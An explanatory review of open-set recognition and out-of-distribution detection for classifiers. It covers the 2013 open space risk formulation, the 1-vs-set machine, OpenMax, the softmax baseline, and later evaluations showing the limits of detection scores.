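# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as ways of handling unknown unknowns

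## Inputs outside the training classes, and the 2013 definition of open set recognition

Open set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Both fields exist because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It can only output "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence.

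Such a program is called a closed-set classifier because it must assign every input to one of its training classes. It learned from labelled photographs, and the source of those photographs, with its particular mix of breeds, cameras and backgrounds, is the training distribution. A new photograph from the same source is in-distribution (ID). Most modern image classifiers are neural networks that work in two stages. The network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, which one can picture as the coordinates of a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It then uses the features to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit.

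The last step is a function called softmax, which turns logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. With a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", softmax gives "dog" about 95%. With logits of −4 and −7, where the network has found little sign of either animal, softmax gives "dog" the same 95%, because only the difference between the logits matters. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which introduced a replacement called OpenMax, points out that these probabilities cover only the known classes, so none is left for "neither".

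A classifier trained on cats and dogs sometimes gives an airplane a 50–50 split, but not reliably, because training rewards features that separate cats from dogs and doesn't require any that separate animals from aircraft. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 review of the field by Boult, Cruz and colleagues, makes the general point that "uncertain is not unknown". Li and colleagues trained a standard image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. In feature space, the dogs largely overlapped with the cats. A detector that measured distance from the training data reached an AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

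An airplane is an example of semantic shift, a change that brings in new classes. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when the program is given a cartoon of a cat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. In its road-scene example, a bicycle is a new concept for a system that never learned bicycles, while nightfall only makes familiar categories harder to see. A cartoon cat still has a correct label on the program's list, so rejecting it may throw away a good answer, but no label on the list is right for the airplane. Open set recognition deals with new classes. OOD detection is a looser term, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) places both in a family of five tasks that also includes anomaly, novelty and outlier detection.

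### Unknown to the model, unknown to its designers

People often describe these methods as a defence against "unknown unknowns", a phrase with two meanings that are easily confused. One meaning depends on what the system models. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Dietterich (2017) defined known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world about which the computer can reason explicitly. For example, a patient's disease is a known unknown to a diagnostic program that has a variable for the disease and a probability for each value. Unknown unknowns are whatever the system's models do not capture. For the cat-and-dog program, a blurry animal is a known unknown and the airplane is an unknown unknown.

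Dietterich gives two reasons why every AI system has to act on an incomplete model. First, nobody can list every precondition of even a simple action. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs to have no potato in its tail pipe. Second, even if someone could write down a complete model, learning it would take an enormous training set, because a learned model's error rate rises roughly with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data.

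His own research group ran into this problem with insects. Ecologists judge the health of streams by netting the insects that live in them, and the group had trained a vision system to sort specimens into 54 taxonomic groups. It did well on a separate test set, but real net samples also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other bugs. The classifier could only assign an image to one of its 54 classes, so it would label every twig as an insect. The group tried a rule that abstained when confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system wrongly rejected more than 20% of the insects it had learned and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects. In a separate test on images of letters, the group put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier, with A and B as the known classes and C to Z as the unknown ones. To miss fewer than 5% of the unknown letters,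 the detector had to reject half of the As and Bs.

The twigs were unknown to the model but not to Dietterich's group, who knew what comes up in a net. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "unknown unknowns" in the other, stricter sense, for hazards that are "unknown and unidentified" by people. Its example is the 1987 stock market crash, which was a known unknown to a prescient few and an unknown unknown to nearly everyone else. Whether something counts as unknown therefore depends on whose knowledge is in question. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) makes the same point about novelty in general, noting that an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. Because an agent perceives the world only through its sensors, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in the agent's observations,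 and in the agent's internal state.

A class's status can also change with the training data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) sorts classes into four categories, following Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. "Known unknown classes" are labelled negative examples, such as a folder of background images, and "unknown unknown classes" are those about which the model had no information of any kind during training. If Dietterich's group had photographed a few thousand twigs and trained the model on them as "not an insect", twigs would have moved from the unknown unknown classes to the known unknown classes.

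Open set recognition addresses what is unknown to the model. It could in principle also catch an input that no designer had imagined, because a rejection rule needs no list of things to reject. This works only if the hazard involves an unusual input. Dietterich mentions a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport as soon as possible and takes the order literally. Such a car could injure someone on roads exactly like those in its training data.

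### Why half of all space comes out as "dog"

Before 2013, engineers had built many systems that could reject inputs, especially for face recognition, but the work had mostly concerned how to evaluate them. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition. They worked with the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest possible gap between two groups of training points. In a linear SVM, the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more.

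Suppose the class of interest is "dog" and the other training classes are frogs and birds. The linear SVM puts a plane between the dogs and the rest, and labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far away it is. That includes a raccoon that happens to fall on that side and a point a million times farther out, where no photograph has ever landed. The wide gap between the known groups helps with errors near the boundary, but it doesn't limit the "dog" region in other directions, where there is often no training point on the far side from which to measure a gap. The linear one-class SVM, which learns from dogs alone, has the same problem. It separates the dogs from the origin of the feature space, so its "dog" region is also a half-space.

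Scheirer and colleagues wanted first of all a number for how open a problem is. They proposed

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) ),

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. If the three counts are equal, openness is 0% and the problem is closed. Adding testing classes pushes it up, and the square root keeps it from rushing to 100% after the first few. In the paper's main series of tests, openness ran from 42% with 30 training classes to 82% with 3. Those percentages come out of the formula if one counts 88 testing and 88 target classes: 60/176 is 0.34, whose square root is 0.58, and 6/176 is 0.034, whose square root is 0.18.

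The formula is flawed because it can give a negative openness, as Geng and colleagues show with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replace the target count with the training count. With their version, openness in the same tests would range from about 29% to 74%, so an openness figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. Openness also measures only how many classes are missing, not how closely they resemble the known ones.

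### Open space risk

The central idea of the paper is a cost for claiming territory without evidence. Open space is the region of feature space far from all training examples. There, Scheirer and colleagues argue, a classifier has no good basis for any label. They appeal to the principle of indifference, the old rule that alternatives deserve equal probability when nothing speaks for one over another. One cannot spread probability evenly over an infinite space, because the total would not be 1. So they enclose the training data and a great deal of surrounding emptiness in one large ball and compare volumes inside it:

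open space risk = volume of open space labelled "dog" / total volume labelled "dog".

Open space risk is close to 0 if a classifier assigns the label "dog" only near known examples of dogs, and it approaches 1 as more of the region labeled "dog" lies far from them.

Low risk alone is easy to get, since a classifier can refuse nearly everything. The definition of the open set recognition problem therefore has two terms. Given examples of the class of interest and of some other known classes, with further classes that turn up only in testing, the task is to find the recognition function *f* that minimises

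open space risk(*f*) + λ × training error(*f*),

where λ is a constant that sets the weight of mistakes on the training data. One can add hard limits too, for instance a maximum rate of false acceptances for a face recognition gate. The formulation has lasted. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), on a very different kind of data, still presents this trade-off as the motivation for most later methods.

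How bad is a half-space by this measure? Take a ball of radius *r* that holds all the training data, and around the same centre a much larger ball of radius *R*. Count everything between the two as open space. The SVM's plane cuts through both balls, and to keep the sums simple let it pass through the centre, so that half of each ball is "dog". The volume of a ball in *d* dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power *d*. The part of the "dog" region that lies near the data is then (*r*/*R*)^*d* of the whole, and

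open space risk ≈ 1 − (*r*/*R*)^*d*.

When *R* is twice *r*, the share of the outer ball's volume that lies outside the inner ball is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten. One of the feature sets in the paper has 3,780 dimensions. There, even if the outer ball is only 1% wider, the inner ball, which is the region near the data, makes up less than one part in 10^16 of its volume. Almost all of the space that the SVM labels "dog" is therefore outside the region its training data covers.

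The calculation is right, but it uses volume as a stand-in for how often a classifier accepts inputs from unknown classes. The two agree if those inputs are spread evenly through feature space, but real ones aren't. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied inputs from new classes that are close to known ones, in collections that included bird species and aircraft models. Classifiers accepted many of these inputs with high confidence, and a stronger network could make the problem worse. Such inputs are barely in open space, so a method could reduce open space risk to zero and still accept them. Scheirer and colleagues called their ratio "only one theoretical possibility" and left room for definitions that account for where unknown classes are likely to fall, though these would need assumptions about classes nobody has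 seen.

### A second plane

Their first solution, the 1-vs-set machine, is a small change to the SVM. It adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs, and classifies an input as "dog" only if it lies between the two planes. This shrinks the "dog" region from a half-space to a slab.

The procedure begins with an ordinary linear SVM, which scores each training example by its distance from the boundary. The near plane starts at the SVM's own margin and the far plane at the highest-scoring dog. A search then shifts each plane inward or outward from one training score to the next, and keeps the moves that lower the sum of slab risk and training error. The two main parts of slab risk are *w* and 1/*w*, where *w* is the width of the slab divided by the width needed to hold all the training dogs. The *w* term grows as the slab widens and takes in more open space, while 1/*w*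 grows as the slab narrows and begins to exclude dogs that were not in the training set. Their sum is smallest at *w* = 1, where the slab just fits the training dogs, but training error pulls the planes away from that point when negative examples lie inside the slab. Two further settings, called pressures, let the user tighten or loosen each plane at the end.

With the second plane, the region labelled "dog" is a slab. As the large ball grows, the slab's volume inside it grows like *R*^(*d*−1) and the ball's volume like *R*^*d*, so the slab's share of the ball falls to zero. Scheirer and colleagues conclude that the slab's open space risk in the two-ball model is zero. But their definition divides by the volume labelled "dog", not the volume of the whole ball. On that definition the slab does hardly better than the half-space, because nearly all of an endless slab is also far from the data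 (about 1 − (*r*/*R*)^(*d*−1) of it). The share of the whole ball labelled "dog" is arguably the more useful figure, since it is the chance that a point picked at random from the ball gets that label, which is about one half for the SVM and close to zero for the slab.

Still, the slab is infinite. A point can be arbitrarily far from every dog in a direction parallel to the planes and still be labeled a dog. Boult and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2013 paper, describe open set algorithms as ones that provably bound the risk from unknown classes, and an infinite region does not fit that description well. Geng and colleagues say directly that each class still occupies unbounded space under a slab model, so open space risk remains. The 2013 paper named an extension to radial basis function (RBF) kernels as the next step. These kernels allow curved boundaries and regions of bounded volume.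 Scheirer and other colleagues later built a classifier along those lines that gives a positive label only to regions of finite size.

### The experiments

To test the machine on unknown classes, the paper used known classes that had been kept out of training. Accuracy is a misleading score when images from outside the class vastly outnumber images from within it. In the paper's example, a classifier finds only 1 of 100 positive images but correctly rejects all 100,000 negative ones, so it is 99.9% accurate but useless. The paper instead used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that the system accepts). The classifier in the example has a precision of 100%, a recall of 1% and an F-measure of about 2%.

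The training images and positive test images came from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs. The negative test images came from ImageNet, a much larger collection, so that quirks of the training collection could not improve the results. The experiment used 88 randomly chosen classes, and each served as the positive class in five runs. Training in each run used 70 positive images and 14 images from each of five other classes, about 5% of the classes in the experiment. Testing used 30 positive images and 435 negative images spread over all 87 other classes. A harder version used 212 classes and 6,330 negative test images per run.

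"Toward Open Set Recognition" plots F-measures for the 25 of the 88 classes on which the 1-vs-set machine scored highest. The machine beat the ordinary linear SVM on all 25, but the statistical tests over all classes are better evidence because they avoid this selection. Across both sets of classes and two kinds of image features, the 1-vs-set machines had a significantly higher F-measure than the linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The version trained with negative examples also beat SVMs with RBF kernels in all but one. Those SVMs ran at their software's default settings, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

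As the number of negative training classes fell from 30 to 3, openness rose from 42% to 82% and the F-measure of every machine fell. Part of that decline must come from the thinner training data, since in this design a more open test also has fewer classes to learn from. At the most open setting, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the RBF SVM. If this test also ran through 88 classes five times, there were 191,400 negative images, and the reduction was roughly four or five false acceptances per hundred of them. This is a real gain from one extra plane, but hardly the "drastic" reduction the paper describes.

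A second experiment, on faces, separated those two things. The gallery held twelve people, and the number of strangers trying to pass as one of them rose in steps from 0 to 82. With no strangers, the 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had similarly high scores. As strangers were added, the F-measures of both fell. Some drop is expected from any imperfect classifier, because more negative images mean more chances for a false acceptance, but the SVM's score fell much further, a difference that the test without strangers had not shown.

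## OpenMax: adding an "unknown" answer to a deep network

The simplest way to let a deep network answer "unknown" is to reject every input whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, say 50%. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult of the University of Colorado, who proposed OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, thought this too weak. A threshold rejects inputs the network is uncertain about, and they expected the network to be uncertain about only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes.

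Their most striking evidence came from pictures that mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred "fooling images" for AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their program repeatedly altered images at random and, for each class, kept the image that the network scored highest. When the program changed individual pixels, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the network's median confidence in these images was only about 22%, though for 45 classes the program had found an image that scored at least 99%. When the program instead altered a small formula for drawing regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for real photographs, and many images scored 99.99% or more. The "baseball" was red stitching on a white background. To score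 highly, an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to protect networks that read handwritten digits by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and retraining. The new network recognised the old fooling images, but the program could still evolve new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Each batch became a known unknown class, but there were always more fooling images outside it.

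### Comparing the whole pattern of scores

A softmax threshold uses only the highest probability. OpenMax uses all the logits, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logit for "hammerhead", but also those for great white sharks, whales and large fish, while those for "dog" and "baseball" stay low. They supposed that most classes have a fairly steady pattern of this kind. A fooling image raises the logit for one class without the matching changes in related classes, so its pattern is unusual for that class even when its top score is very high.

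To measure "wrong", OpenMax treats the activation vector as a point in space. It needs some preparation for each class but no retraining of the network. First, average the activation vectors of all the training images of that class that the network classified correctly. Then measure how far each of those images lies from the average, take the largest distances (20 of them in the main test), and fit a Weibull curve to them. The Weibull distribution is a family of curves that statisticians use to describe extreme values. For an input at distance *d* from the class average, the fitted curve gives

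*F*(*d*) = 1 − exp(−((*d* − τ)/λ)^κ),

where τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. *F* is close to 0 at distances that are ordinary for the class and climbs towards 1 beyond its most outlying examples, so OpenMax uses it as the probability that the input is an outlier. Each class gets its own curve because the classes differ in how widely their examples scatter. A single distance limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

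When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top ten. The class in place *i* gives up part of its logit:

amount given up = logit × (10 − *i*)/10 × *F*(*d*),

with *d* the distance from that class's average. The amounts given up by the ten classes add up to the logit of a new class, "unknown". Softmax then runs over the known classes and "unknown" together. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" comes out highest, and also if the highest probability is below a threshold, so the older test remains as a second check.

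The third line of the published algorithm contains a mistake. It uses exp(−…), but the paper's text specifies the Weibull cumulative probability, 1 − exp(−…). As printed, the line would leave a very distant input's scores unchanged and remove most of the score from an input at the class average. The formula above follows the text.

Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 6, 3 and 1. Plain softmax gives the top class 0.95. To keep the sums short, this example revises only that class and at full weight, though the paper gives first place a weight of 0.9. If the image lies far from the class average and *F* is 0.9, 5.4 of the top class's logit moves to "unknown" and 0.6 remains. Softmax over 0.6, 3, 1 and 5.4 then gives "unknown" about 0.90. The second class rises from 0.05 to 0.08 because the top class's logit has shrunk. With the paper's weight of 0.9, "unknown" would get 0.83,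 still by far the highest probability.

Now suppose that *F* is 0.05. The class's activation falls by only 0.3, to 5.7, and its final probability is about 0.93. A typical member of the class should get this result, but so does an unknown object whose activation vector lands near the class average, because OpenMax uses no other information about the object.

OpenMax also relies on the top logit being positive. Suppose the logits are −4 for "dog" and −7 for "cat", as before, and *F* is 0.9 for "dog". Removing nine tenths of −4 raises the "dog" logit to −0.4, and "unknown" gets −3.6. "Dog" ends up with a probability of 96%, slightly more than softmax gave it. A negative top logit should be rare in a network with 1,000 classes, but the algorithm doesn't prevent it.

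### What the theorem bounds

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* proves that OpenMax is formally an open set recognition function, meaning that it limits open space risk. Softmax does not limit this risk, because if the leading logit grows while the others stay fixed, the leading class's probability keeps rising, however far the point is from any training example. OpenMax reduces a class's logit by a larger fraction as the point gets farther from that class, so a suitable threshold on the "unknown" probability should confine every known class to a bounded region.

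The proof uses two theorems from work on a larger task, open world recognition. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines this task as detecting inputs from unknown classes, having people label them, and then learning the new classes without retraining from scratch. The first theorem concerns scores that decrease with distance from the training data. With a high enough threshold, each such score accepts only a bounded region. The union of finitely many bounded regions is also bounded, so a threshold on a non-negative weighted sum of these scores can make open space risk arbitrarily small. The second theorem extends this result to linear transformations of the feature space.

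The bound therefore holds for activation vectors, but not necessarily for images, because a deep network is not a linear transformation and any number of strange images may land in the small region around the average baseball. A safe threshold may still not be useful, because, as Bendale and Boult caution, a classifier with zero open space risk may barely generalise beyond its training examples. The proof also has a gap. The first theorem covers only non-negative sums, and the example with −4 and −7 shows that the conclusion can fail when every logit is negative.

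### The test on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a ready-made AlexNet that classified about 57% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. Their test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 classes the network had learned, 15,000 from 360 categories that the ImageNet contest had used in 2010 and dropped by 2012, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues.

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, against 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine on the same logits. It got 3,450 more images right than softmax with its best threshold (4.3% of the test) and 9,847 more than the plain network (12.3%). A simple threshold therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over the plain network. The F-measure gap between OpenMax and thresholded softmax is also small, since the axis of the plot comparing them runs only from 0.56 to 0.60.

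A good part of OpenMax's improvement over softmax probably came from rejecting fooling images. OpenMax lowered the probability of "baseball" for one fooling image from 1.00 under softmax to 0.00, while a real baseball stayed at 0.94. For a photograph of rocks, the probability of "baseball" was 0.15 under softmax and 0.17 under OpenMax. Bendale and Boult reported in the paper's supplement that OpenMax is much better at rejecting fooling images than real objects from unknown classes. The comparison also favored OpenMax, because Nguyen and colleagues had made their images to score highly under softmax, and nobody in this test made any to fool OpenMax. Bendale and Boult argued that doing so would be hard, because the image would also have to imitate the relative scores of the 999 other classes. Later attackers did defeat OpenMax by targeting the network's features.

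OpenMax also requires its user to choose the rejection threshold, the number of distances in each Weibull fit and the number of classes to revise. Bendale and Boult tested combinations of these settings on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes. Fitting the curve to more distances made OpenMax reject more of the unknown images, but beyond 20 distances it also rejected so many known objects that the F-measure fell. Revising more than ten classes brought almost no gain. This procedure uses known unknown classes to tune a method meant for unknown unknown ones. Bendale and Boult acknowledged this, writing that they wanted only a rough calibration because tuning over the space of unknown unknowns "cannot be done experimentally".

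### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

The paper describes cases where OpenMax fails. An unknown species of shark may produce logits that are weak overall but have nearly the same pattern as a hammerhead's, which puts it too close to the average hammerhead for OpenMax to reject it. The method keeps the uncertainty threshold for such cases, but the threshold doesn't always help. ImageNet's 2012 classes include "streetcar" but not "subway train". For a photograph of a subway train, softmax gave "streetcar" a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised it to 0.64.

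The same limit applies to adversarial images, which are ordinary photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. One such change made the network label a hammerhead a "scuba diver", and OpenMax rejected the image because sharks and divers have very different patterns. After the image was slightly blurred, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. Bendale and Boult expected that OpenMax would accept a hammerhead image altered to be labelled a great white shark.

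OpenMax also makes mistakes on known objects. It rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9991, and it relabelled a police van as an ambulance.

By 2019 Boult was less hopeful about the whole approach. In a review that year, he and his colleagues judged current techniques "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially for deep networks". Part of the problem is that a deep network can map unknown inputs to the same features as known ones. If a twig and a stonefly end up at the same point, no curve fitted around the stoneflies can separate them.

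Larger tests support this. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenMax and several other methods on parts of ImageNet. Most of the methods could reject classes that had served as negative examples in training, but they tended to do poorly on entirely new classes, especially in hard conditions.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three test designs and the same type of network, ResNet-50. Where known and unknown classes were very different, OpenMax had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 95.3% for the highest softmax probability. In a harder design, the figures were 83.4% and 80.1%. In the third, which drew known and unknown classes from the same branches of the category tree, both methods scored 86.4%, so the Weibull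 curves gave no improvement. GHOST, a newer method that also accounts for how large an input's features are, beat both in all three designs, with 99.1%, 88.9% and 88.6%.

These two studies used a later version of OpenMax, which works on the features from the layer before the logits and measures distance only by angle. The original supplement noted that angle alone does not keep a class within a bounded region, because a point can lie in the right direction and still be arbitrarily far away. The version used in current comparisons therefore lacks the boundedness that the 2015 theorem was meant to guarantee. Restoring it would not separate classes whose features overlap, however, because, as van den Bergh and colleagues point out, no method that works on a trained network's features can do that.

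## The softmax baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

Bendale and Boult had judged a threshold on softmax probabilities too weak and built OpenMax to replace it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well the plain softmax probability could detect whether a network will misclassify an input and, separately, whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Either can be true without the other. If the cat-and-dog program calls a blurry cat a dog, it makes an error on a familiar kind of input. If it labels a cartoon cat correctly, the input is unfamiliar but there is no error.

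The softmax baseline detects both errors and unfamiliar inputs with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the softmax value of the predicted class. Any classifier that ends in a softmax already computes this value, so the method needs no retraining and no curve fitted for each class. A low MSP marks an input as likely misclassified in tests of error detection, and as probably out-of-distribution in tests that include unfamiliar inputs.

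### Useful for ranking, misleading as a probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%, which, taken literally, would mean the network was fairly sure the noise was a digit. Real digits usually scored even higher, and a detector needs only that difference. The scores are high because softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

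AUROC measures how well the scores rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. As the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, the detector accepts more inputs of both kinds. Plotting the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. For digits against the noise, AUROC was 90%, so a random digit scored higher than a random piece of noise nine times out of ten.

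These are some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, from easy to hard:

| What the network learned | Unfamiliar inputs | Average MSP on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Uniform random noise | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
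| Posts on 15 newsgroup subjects | Posts on 5 held-out subjects | 65% | 75% |
| Parts of speech in newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The average MSP predicts the AUROC poorly. Posts on the held-out newsgroup subjects had the lowest average in the table but were hard to detect, presumably because many posts on familiar subjects also scored low. The weblogs were the hardest to detect, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblog text was unusually close to the training text.

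For detecting errors, the AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. The probabilities were again misleading, with an average MSP of 86% on misclassified digits.

Because MSP is used to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs, a low score often doesn't show which of the two has occurred. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.70%. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored almost the same in both comparisons (89.67% and 89.66%) and was no better than guessing at finding errors (50.03%). In their method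 section, Hendrycks and Gimpel count only correctly classified test examples as in-distribution. If all their figures follow that rule, the figures exclude the familiar inputs that MSP most easily confuses with unfamiliar ones.

A speech test in the 2016 paper shows the same dependence on errors. The network assigned a speech sound to each short slice of a recording. Background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains barely raised its error rate, from 29.69% to 30.43%. MSP's AUROC for detecting changed inputs averaged 80% across eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings, and was only 68% for restaurant noise. These results were arguably reasonable for a predictor of errors, since the network made few new ones, but they made MSP a weak detector of changed inputs.

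Hendrycks and Gimpel then added an "abnormality module" to the network. One part reconstructs the input from the network's internal features, and another learns to tell clean training examples from ones with artificial noise. The module's average AUROC was 97%. The training noise (white, pink and brown) differed from the test noise, so the module had learned something more general than its examples. But training had made noise a known unknown, and the module's lowest score, 90%, was on Chinese speech, the only one of the nine tests without added noise.

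They left open whether a detector could tell known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A single score probably can't. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors for CIFAR-10 networks separated several kinds of unfamiliar image from the familiar ones, but were much worse at telling the unfamiliar kinds apart because their scores overlapped heavily. A detector also can't determine from an image alone whether the designers had foreseen it.

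### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of this type will not solve the problem. MSP and other logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label fits. Feature-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space. Neither type of score measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

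Feature distance had failed on dogs that shared most of their features with cats, and confidence failed in a similar test. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network has good reason to be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from new classes, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6.

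Another reported measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets 95% because it accepts 95% of both kinds of input. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, MSP averaged 66.5%, and three other logit-based scores averaged more than 60%. For the largest model, MSP still accepted between 45% and 56% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the collection.

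The language results look worse. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR@95 was 95–96%, no better than guessing. On material adapted from questions about Wikipedia, it was 83–88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text. The three labels still apply to the caption pairs, however, so a model that labels those pairs correctly has no need to reject them.

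Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the core of the argument in mathematical form. The best possible score for telling the two distributions apart is

*p*_OOD(*x*) / *p*_ID(*x*),

the probability density of input *x* under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The classifier's uncertainty appears nowhere in this ratio. The top half is the trouble, since nobody can write down the distribution of inputs that nobody foresaw.

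A score can measure the wrong quantity and still correlate with the right one, as MSP's 95% on scene photographs shows. But the strength of the correlation depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which the user doesn't have in advance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, recorded how switching off parts of a network changed its internal responses. In 19 settings, a simple classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could pick it out from these responses with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only to familiar data did not match this performance. The responses mostly contained the information needed to identify the unfamiliar class, but using it required examples of that class.

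Li and colleagues found something similar in ImageNet networks. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on memos. After the model was retrained without them, the AUROC was 0.911.

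### Attempts at repair

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for them. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this improved detection for most collections of new classes. It didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, where the classes are familiar but the images look different from those in training. Training the network to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of unusual images apparently also makes it less able to recognise familiar objects in such images.

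Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data. Where they disagree, the data don't determine the answer. This is called epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove. Ensembles are popular for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but training on thousands more cats and dogs would make the networks agree more without making an airplane any less new to them. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer, on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. It got worse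 at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew, until it performed about as well as a single ordinary network. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the methods that detected unfamiliar inputs best were often not the best at identifying avoidable error.

Scale helps more. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better detection by MSP. Part of the improvement arose because some of the best models had already trained on the larger image collection that supplied the "new" classes. Even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might remove some of it.

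Higher accuracy also stops improving detection at some point. Across the 56 versions of ResNet-50 that Krumpl and colleagues studied, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard version. Beyond that, it declined so slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08) that it is safer to say further accuracy brought no benefit. No detector was best for every version.

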